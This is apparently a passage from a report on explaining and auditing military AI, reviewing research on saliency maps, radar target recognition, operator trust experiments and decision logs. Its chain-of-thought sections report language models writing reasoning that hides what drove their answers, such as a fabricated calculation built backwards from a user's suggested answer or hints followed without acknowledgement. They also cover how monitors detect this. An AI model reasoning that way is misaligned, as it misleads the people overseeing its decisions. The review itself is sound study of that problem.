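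Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the tasks behind those results. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which decided the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the check. The paper still agreed that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but it conceded that the correct map is generally unknown. Passing the check therefore rules out only one error, a map that doesn't depend on the model.

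Those tests used classifiers, which label a whole image, but the drone's software is an object detector, which also draws boxes around objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) combined three detectors with four explanation methods and scored how much the maps changed when they randomised the detectors' weights. All four methods scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0, but two of them scored only 1 on an older detector, Faster R-CNN. The scores are rough because they came from visual judgements of 15 detections, but they show that a method that works on one supplier's detector may fail on another's. The results also varied between classes of object.

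Explanation methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an experiment with six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean they ranked the features identically. They also cite attacks that can produce almost any attribution map the attacker wants while barely changing the prediction. A supplier could use such an attack to make a poor detector look sensible. To address the disagreements between methods, they propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind each reported attribution.

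The most general negative result is mathematical and comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which studies methods with two attractive properties. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the features don't interact, each gets the credit it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, have both.

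Suppose a tester wants to know whether the detector's score rises or falls as the army adds canvas to a truck, and has only the attribution to go on. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the score falls, and specificity the guaranteed chance of one when it rises. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. This is because these methods also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be nothing like the truck. Two models that respond to canvas in opposite ways can produce the same attribution if someone adjusts how they behave on inputs far from the truck.

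The theorem applies to flexible classes of models, including neural networks, and concerns the worst case. A real detector might behave better, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image experiments tested the effect of single pixels, though, which is harder to determine than whether the load bed matters as a whole.

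### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. Counterfactual explanations follow the same idea. They state a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the canvas, the detector would have labelled this truck civilian". A tester can easily verify this by making the change and running the detector again.

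It is hard to choose which changes to test. The two-cue detector has only four possible inputs, so four runs test it completely, but a photograph divided into 20 regions, each shown or hidden, has more than a million combinations. A heat map can narrow the search by suggesting which region to change first, as it could for a red team. Several different changes may also flip the same label, so a supplier who reports only one could mislead. The network can react to traces of editing in an altered photograph, which is a reason to drive a real truck onto the range with and without its canvas.

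Example-based explanations point to the training data instead. The software might show that the forty training images the network represents as most similar to the flagged truck are all of army lorries with canvas covers. That is a useful hint about what went wrong, but the resemblance doesn't prove that those images caused the label. The direct test is to remove them, retrain the network and see whether the score drops. Retraining a large model for every question would be very expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the effect, which Barez and colleagues also survey. An army that wants either kind of evidence has to secure access to the training data in the contract.

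### Target recognition that relied on the grass

Even imperfect explanations can expose serious faults, as in one documented case from military radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes a moving radar receives. Researchers often test recognition software on MSTAR, a collection of these images that Sandia National Laboratory gathered in the 1990s. Networks can identify its ten classes of target with more than 99% accuracy.

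In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) at China's National University of Defense Technology investigated which parts of each image the networks were using. They divided each image into the target, its shadow and the surrounding ground, known as clutter, and calculated Shapley values for the three regions. They replaced missing regions with random noise because black would have looked like a shadow.

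The eight networks tested classified between 92.8% and 98.2% of the test images correctly. Between 27% and 50% of the credit for their outputs went to the clutter, meaning the ground around the target. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also relied most on the ground. In another network, the target itself counted against the correct answer for four of the ten classes. The images all showed flat grassland, but the ground differed slightly between classes, and these differences were the same in the training and test sets. The networks had partly learned to recognise the ground, which could not be seen from their accuracy figures.

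Other evidence supports this finding, even if the theorem raises doubts about results that depend on Shapley values. Earlier researchers had cut the targets out of the images and found that networks still beat chance using only the ground. Li and colleagues also randomized the brightness of the ground so that it no longer matched the class, and the clutter's share fell. A different baseline might change the exact percentages, but it is hard to dispute that the networks used the background.

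Engineers can use the same kind of measurement to improve a design. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a radar recogniser trained to ignore clutter. Its developers examined images of tanks with different backgrounds and with the contrast between target and clutter raised or lowered by 3 decibels. Across the methods they compared, the share of the output attributed to clutter fell from 0.36 to 0.06, which was IRASNet's score, while the share attributed to the target rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

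When conditions change, the explanation can become less reliable, as well as the detector. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write from the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre that explainability in object detection "often degrades under data shift", when the images in use differ from those in training, but they give no figures. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, identify a further problem with radar, which is that the standard Shapley method wrongly treats features as independent. If it removes a vehicle but keeps its shadow, it tests the network on an image that no radar would record, and the result may reveal little about how the network handles real ones.

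Evidence on military imagery is patchy. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) found that researchers had scarcely studied explanations for radar images. These results also need new tests before they are applied to infrared or ordinary video, since maps can fail on one detector and work on another even when both process the same photographs.

### Tracing the computation inside a language model

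Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation that leads from a model's input to its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Because a single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others, dropped the weak links and grouped the rest into a diagram.

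When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, the researchers then tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, since they changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

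The method's main limitation is coverage. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone investigating a strike has only the prompt that led to it and can't switch to another, as a researcher can. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. If a language model recommended a road after reading a hundred intelligence reports, a staff officer would particularly want to know why it relied on the one that was false.

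The tools have since improved. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends tracing to models that generate images, but each diagram explains only one internal feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described such explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale to large models. An analyst who finds one mechanism may not be able to tell whether it produced the output alone or together with others. Barez and colleagues also mention recent work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language, which would be an example of Wood's opacity in principle.

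All of this requires access to the model's internals. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sends back only text, the army can't trace anything.

### When the model writes its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation and takes almost no extra effort to obtain, but Lindsey and colleagues found a case where it was false. They gave the model a sum that involved the cosine of a large number and told it the answer the user had worked out by hand. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but the diagram showed it working backwards from the user's answer. When they changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to reach the new one.

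Tracing every sentence this way is impractical, though *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the method to selected parts of the reasoning. Most researchers use less demanding tests, such as planting a hint and checking whether a model that used it mentions doing so in its output.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. He used six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 of them the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had evidently influenced it. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledged that influence.

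Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those citing an expert and 35.5% of those saying the model had given the answer before. This is worrying for a military headquarters, where a prompt might easily mention which plan the general prefers and the model might follow that preference without saying so.

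The rates also depend on the judge. A second judge, which began by searching for key phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% and ranked seventh of the 12 models under the first judge, but scored 98.9% and ranked first under the second. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study had found 39%. The difference is probably due in part to Young's more explicit hints. A contract that required "90% faithful reasoning" would mean little unless it also specified the hints and the judge.

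Officers who see only the final answer would learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An army should therefore insist on seeing the reasoning as well as the recommendation.

Other tests check whether the answer changes when the reasoning is altered or removed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four established ones: asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite mistakes or filler, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 advanced models to measure how much their answers depended on each step. General-purpose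 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18%. DeepSeek-R1 models scored 36–40% when judging the tone of a text and 91–93% on mathematics. A low score means that a reader can't assume the answer followed from the steps. It doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, because removing a sentence may not change the answer if another sentence contains the same information.

The high scores on mathematics fit a more hopeful finding, that a model has to write out its steps when a task is too hard to do without them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally holds. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about a long calculation of a convoy's fuel needs than about a quick judgement of which source to believe.

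Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that a model's reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being faithful, or faithful without being useful. In one experiment, a monitor could tell which answers a hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another experiment, on software security flaws, internal measurements found relevant information that had a causal influence, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer. They want developers to report evidence for each property separately.

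Newer models seem to be improving. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that developers' own audits still find unfaithful reasoning in the most advanced public models, but that more powerful models tend to do better. Buyers have reason to be careful about extrapolating from this trend. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests remain tied to particular tasks, and a model trained to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve on another.

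### Do readable models lose accuracy?

If explanations of opaque models are this unreliable, an army could require models whose workings people can understand. The usual objection is that such models perform worse, and in war a less accurate detector can also lead to deaths.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on its design. According to Barez and colleagues, concept bottleneck models do worse when the list of concepts leaves out something useful. Models with few internal connections also lose accuracy, but developers can recover it by making them larger. A larger model may be fine on a server but might not fit on a small drone, which has limited battery and computing power.

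Public evidence on military tasks doesn't settle the matter. Engineers have proposed interpretable designs, such as the radar recogniser in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), but a good score on a standard set of images would not show how such a design performs over new terrain. The MSTAR case suggests that standard tests may overstate how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. A model restricted to the vehicle can't use the grass around it, so it might score a few points lower on the test but perform better in the field. Relying less on the background doesn't necessarily lower test accuracy, either. Of Li and colleagues' eight networks, the one that relied least on background clutter was 97.2% accurate, better than five of the others.

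An army could test whether an opaque model outperforms a readable one by having bidders enter both kinds in the same trial, over terrain that appears in neither model's training data. If the opaque model performs much better, the army has a good reason to accept it.

### What a tester could certify today

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), by Browne and Bailey of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, proposes gates that military AI should pass before deployment. The paper accepts that full explainability may be out of reach for many models, and asks assessors to consider how much "black box" risk a system brings. Testers can make that assessment more definite by certifying whether changing one specific factor changes an output, though they can't certify that they have found every reason for it.

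| Software | What a tester could certify | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gun | The documented rule and the stored measurements reproduce each decision to fire | Whether the rule suits the situation |
| Image model with built-in concepts | The label follows from the displayed concepts | What the model reacts to when it scores each concept |
| Ordinary image detector | Named changes, such as a new background or a canvas cover, alter the label in no more than a set share of scenes; the heat maps change when testers scramble this detector's weights | The full reason for any one label |
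| Language model with accessible weights | How often a named influence changes the answer, and how often the reasoning admits it; for some outputs, part of the internal mechanism | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| Language model run by the supplier | The same effects on answers, and admissions if the supplier shows the reasoning | Anything about the internal mechanism |

For the truck detector, a condition might be that the label changes in no more than four of 200 scenes when testers replace the background. The numbers are invented, but a supplier could fail such a test, and probably would if its network had learned to recognise grass.

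A language model would need more runs, because a run counts only when the hint changes the answer. To be 95% confident that the model's reasoning omits a superior's known preference in fewer than 1 in 20 of the cases where that preference decided the answer, the army would need 59 such cases with no omissions. In Young's experiment, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, so 59 cases would take roughly 130 to 300 runs. Across all his kinds of hint, none of the 12 models had an omission rate below 1 in 20 according to the first judge, but three did according to the second.

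## Do explanations help operators make better decisions?

A faithful explanation is useful to an operator only if it improves the operator's decisions. If the drone's screen shows why the detector boxed a truck, the operator should become more likely to accept the box when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Accepting outputs without adequate checking is called automation bias, and rejecting good advice because it came from a machine is called algorithm aversion.

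Real accidents are hard to sort into these categories. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after Patriot missile systems made identification errors and crews relied on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner as the opposite error, because in its account the combat system identified the plane correctly and the crew overrode it. But Wood blames the same disaster partly on overconfidence in that system. Experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can control whether the machine is right.

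### How trust can rise without better decisions

Suppose an operator judges 100 vehicles that the detector has labelled military. The label is right for 80 of them, and the other 20 are civilian trucks. The numbers are invented:

| What the screen shows | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | All labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 60 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
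| Box and a persuasive explanation | 68 | 13 | 81 | 75 |
| Box and a useful explanation | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 81 labels instead of 65, and she would probably report more trust in the detector. She still makes 75 correct decisions, but her errors are more dangerous because she accepts 13 civilian trucks as military instead of 5.

Counting correct decisions can also mislead. Let *p* be the share of labels that are right, *a* the rise in her acceptance of right labels and *b* the rise in her acceptance of wrong ones. The share of correct decisions then changes by

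*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

For the persuasive explanation, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, so the two terms cancel at *p* = 0.8. If the detector were right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), the same explanation would add five correct decisions per hundred. A trial on easy scenes would therefore show an improvement, even though the explanation had only made the operator agree more often.

A better approach is to record the operator's answer before and after she sees the AI's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, does this. It measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. A merely persuasive explanation raises the first rate and lowers the second, while a useful one raises at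 least one without lowering the other.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA funded a large research programme on explanations for users. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the theory behind the programme's evaluations. Under this theory, explanations should improve a user's mental model (what she knows about the system) and her performance with it. These improvements should lead to appropriate trust. The programme's evaluators accepted that a drone that provides explanations might work more slowly but succeed more often.

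According to slides published by the National Academies, the programme's studies had 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people sorted images of four categories of breast cancer cells. After a short learning period, participants did almost as well as the neural network, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult for people without training in biology. The explanations did not help them.

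*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a more encouraging result from a task based on the video game StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The explanations improved both their mental models and the joint score. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone was responsible. The explanations taught participants to predict when the helper would do well or badly, and why, a skill Wood wants handlers to learn through long practice.

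### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The most direct evidence from military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

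According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter there who had read the paper describes the explanations as three points of source data. If that is right, participants saw evidence about the target rather than an account of how the model works. An army could show operators such evidence, for example the photograph or intercepted call behind a recommendation, even if nobody can interpret the model.

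However, it is not necessarily better for people to follow software as readily as they follow officers. If the software's recommendations were worse than the officers', participants were right to approve fewer of them. The approval gap corresponds to the "all labels accepted" column in the table above. An army would also need to know how many of the additional approvals were mistaken.

Kahn and colleagues did record mistakes, in a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022.

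In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In a regression limited to wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and the two surveys were three years apart.

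Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this figure probably overstates the problem. The cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four out of nine, which makes about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516. The analysis therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would count as averse.

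Cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. It was reasonable for the cadets to believe the researchers' description, but the advice was equally accurate in both cases. A false claim about testing would presumably influence operators just as much, so someone needs to check such claims before operators see them.

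In an Australian experiment, labels imitating those of vision software made no detectable difference to decisions about whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. In one set of clips, participants made the correct decision much less often when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Correct labels had no significant effect even there, where they might have been expected to help.

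The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. In a longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. A drone operator looking at a distant truck at dusk may rely on the label much more. Neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment showed participants the reasons for the AI's output, so both provide more evidence about automation bias than about explanations.

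### What the civilian evidence adds

Most experiments on explanations involve civilians. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

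Comparing people assisted by AI with people alone matters more where law or policy requires a human decision. But comparing them with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, shows when human supervision is likely to catch errors. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

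An operator who can zoom in and see a truck's open load bed is like the bird watchers. With a radar image she can barely interpret, she is more like the people judging hotel reviews. She would want an explanation most when looking at the radar image, which is also when she would be least able to tell whether the explanation was good.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that most gave participants a single session, no practice and no feedback. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI fell further short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but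 it came from only 24 results and its margin of error included zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Time pressure, expertise and the form of the explanation

The evidence on time pressure is thin. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the harder rounds, which had both shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. The experiment can't separate the effects of time and visibility. Wood's warning that combat leaves too little time for explanations is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because participants received no explanations.

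In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate AI background changed their answers after AI advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the survey compared different people instead of following anyone through a course. Still, an army that plans a short general course on AI should check whether graduates become too trusting of AI. Skill at the task also mattered, since people who did well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often.

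More detail does not reliably make an explanation more useful. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) surveys the research and describes one study in which explanations did not significantly outperform a simple confidence score, and another in which the amount of information made no significant difference. It also cites an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system performed. According to the survey, results are often inconsistent because researchers evaluate explanations in different ways.

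Explanations can also make people accept more wrong advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research linking over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found a similar danger when explanations are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead in this way. If the detector reacts to canvas-covered load beds, the explanation can highlight the load bed on both an army lorry and a farm truck. Both highlights look sensible, so they don't help the operator tell the two vehicles apart. She would learn more from a note that the detector often mistakes covered farm trucks for military ones. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it. This supports giving operators a short list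 of known failures, which would have helped the commander in the valley.

### From the laboratory to combat

Laboratory experiments may understate automation bias in combat. The AI in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a detector that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. After a hundred correct boxes in a row, an operator may check the next one less carefully than the cadets did. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas the drone operator sees the box immediately.

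Higher stakes might make operators more cautious, since the Israeli participants became warier of the software as the expected collateral damage rose. But lives aren't at risk in an experiment, and participants aren't exhausted or under fire, so operators in combat may behave differently.

Orders and routines can also outweigh an individual's caution. One commenter at Schneier on Security contrasts the finding of algorithm aversion with reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. According to those reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the crucial decision before any operator looked at the screen. Explaining each target to the operator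 would not change that decision, and an experiment on individual judgement would not measure its effect.

Operators also cannot judge options they do not see. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias from the problem of a system that filters out the alternatives and displays a single "best" target. An accurate explanation of why that target ranked first may still not show the commander what else she could have chosen.

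### Other uses for explanations, and other ways to get checking

The evidence supports using explanations in training more than in combat. On a range, the army knows which trucks are military, so instructors can show the detector's label, the explanation and then the answer. After a few hundred examples, the operator may learn that a highlighted load bed means little when the truck is under canvas. In combat she may get no such feedback, and explanations did worst without it in Berger and colleagues' analysis. Testers and investigators also have time to read explanations that are too long for combat.

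A change to the procedure may help an operator more at the moment of decision than an explanation would. *Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, cites research reporting that such designs can reduce over-reliance. The drone's software could, for example, hide its label until the operator has recorded her own. That takes time, so it suits a planned strike on a parked truck better than defence against an incoming missile. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that also favours making people check an output independently.

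The army could also divide the work differently, for example by having the detector find vehicles and the operator decide which are military. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but not statistically significant, so this approach still needs testing.

### What a condition would have to measure

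A condition that requires an explanation to appear on the screen is easy to meet and proves very little. To show that explanations are useful, testers would have to assign trained operators at random to different displays, give them realistic time limits and record four things:

- how often they accept right outputs;
- how often they accept wrong ones;
- how long they take;
- whether they can predict the system's errors in new scenes.

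Questionnaires about trust are no substitute for testing whether operators make better decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that senior American officers' stated trust in AI for strategic decisions depended partly on international oversight. Officers can reasonably care about oversight, but it would not help them notice that a system had mislabelled a truck.

One comparison group should see the box, the confidence score and the list of known failures without an explanation, since an explanation is worth displaying only if it improves on those. Another group should receive false explanations. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes an experiment that varied how truthful the explanations were and measured agreement with the AI separately from performance. If operators follow false explanations as readily as true ones, the display is only persuading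 them to agree with the AI.

Such a trial needs many wrong outputs. If operators accept 25% of wrong labels without explanations and the army hopes explanations will reduce this to 15%, testers need about 250 wrong labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A detector that is wrong 3% of the time would have to produce more than 8,000 labels per group to yield that many errors. Testers will therefore have to plant errors, but if they plant too many, operators will become more suspicious than they would be in service. With one error in every ten scenes, each group could reach 250 errors by having 50 operators judge 50 scenes each. The trial would need somewhat more than that because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

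The requirement might read, with thresholds invented for illustration: "When given ten seconds to decide, operators who see the explanation must accept at least as high a share of correct labels as operators who see only the confidence score and known failures, and a share of wrong labels at least 10 percentage points lower." If the explanation fails this test, the army should remove it from the operator's screen. It need not reject the detector for that reason if the detector and its crew pass their own tests without the explanation.

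When a language model drafts plans, testers usually can't say which plan was right, but they can plant a mistake and count how many staff officers catch it. For example, they could add a false report that a bridge is down. One group of officers would read the model's explanation, and another would get links to the reports it used. If the second group catches more planted errors, the army should require the links.

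## Can a decision be reconstructed from records?

An army can keep a record of what an operator saw and did even if it removes a poor explanation from her screen. A middle position would therefore require a system to be auditable before fielding, even if nobody can yet explain its outputs. The main attraction of this position is that engineers already know how to build recorders. Read narrowly, the record-keeping duty that senators proposed for autonomous weapons would require much the same thing.

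### Events, replay and cause

Suppose the truck detector labels a farm truck military, an officer approves a strike, and the driver turns out to have been a farmer. An investigator can try to reconstruct the decision at three levels:

- what happened, including which image the detector processed, what it displayed, and who approved the strike and when;
- whether a replay works, so that the same image run through the same software produces the same label;
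- why the detector produced that label and not another.

A good log is enough to establish what happened. Replaying the decision also requires the exact image and a working copy of the software. Finding the cause requires a faithful method of explanation, which nobody can promise for an ordinary image network. The middle position therefore requires records that let investigators establish what happened and replay the decision, and leaves the cause for them to look for afterwards.

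A replay also checks the log. If the stored image scores 0.83 in the replay and the log gives 0.83 for the night of the strike, the investigator almost certainly has the right image and the right version. If it scores 0.40, she has the wrong version or settings, or the record is false.

Once an investigator can reproduce the model's output, she can look for its cause by changing parts of the image, such as a canvas cover. If today's methods fail, someone can try again in five years with better ones, provided the army has kept the image and the model.

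West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing doctrines of command responsibility and state responsibility are enough to hold people accountable, without new rules for AI. She thinks commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline. But relying on existing doctrines makes records more important, because a court deciding what a commander knew or should have known has to find out what information the system gave the commander.

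### The record of one recommendation

Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, a policy note written for GC REAIM, want armies to keep records, logs and key decisions as evidence for auditors in every phase from planning to deployment. For a single strike recommendation, a usable record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Entry | Example for the truck | Question it helps to answer |
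|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The video frame as the detector received it, with time and position | Was the drone where the crew thought it was? |
| Model and software version | A digital fingerprint of the detector's weights and of the program that ran them | Had anyone tested this version? |
| Settings | Draw a box at a score of 0.80 or more | Had someone lowered the threshold? |
| Scores | Military 0.83, civilian 0.15 | How narrowly did the truck pass the threshold? |
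| What the operator saw | A red box marked "high confidence", with no number | Could she have known how narrow it was? |
| Time taken | Six seconds from box to approval | Did she have time to check? |
| Approvals | Two names, and a warning that one of them dismissed | Who decided, and what did they know? |
| Later changes | New weights two days later; a corrected position in the log | Is the evidence still as it was? |

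The scores and the display need separate entries because they can differ. An investigator who had only the scores might blame the operator for ignoring a narrow result that her screen never showed.

The sensor entry is easy to get wrong. Recorders usually compress video to save space, and the compressed copy of a frame might score 0.79 where the original scored 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the replay would produce no box.

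A recorder that stores only detections also leaves out every military vehicle the detector missed. Investigators of a wrongful strike may not need those frames, but testers need them to learn how the detector performs in service. Saving a random sample of frames in which the detector drew no boxes would remedy this with little extra storage.

For a language model, the record should include the full prompt, every document the software supplied to the model, and the final answer. It should also include the model's written reasoning, because Young found that answers often leave out influences that the reasoning mentions.

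### Making tampering visible

People under investigation may be tempted to change a log. Engineers can't prevent this entirely, but they can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. One common hash function, SHA-256, always produces a 32-byte hash, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

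To protect a whole log, the software links each record to the ones before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

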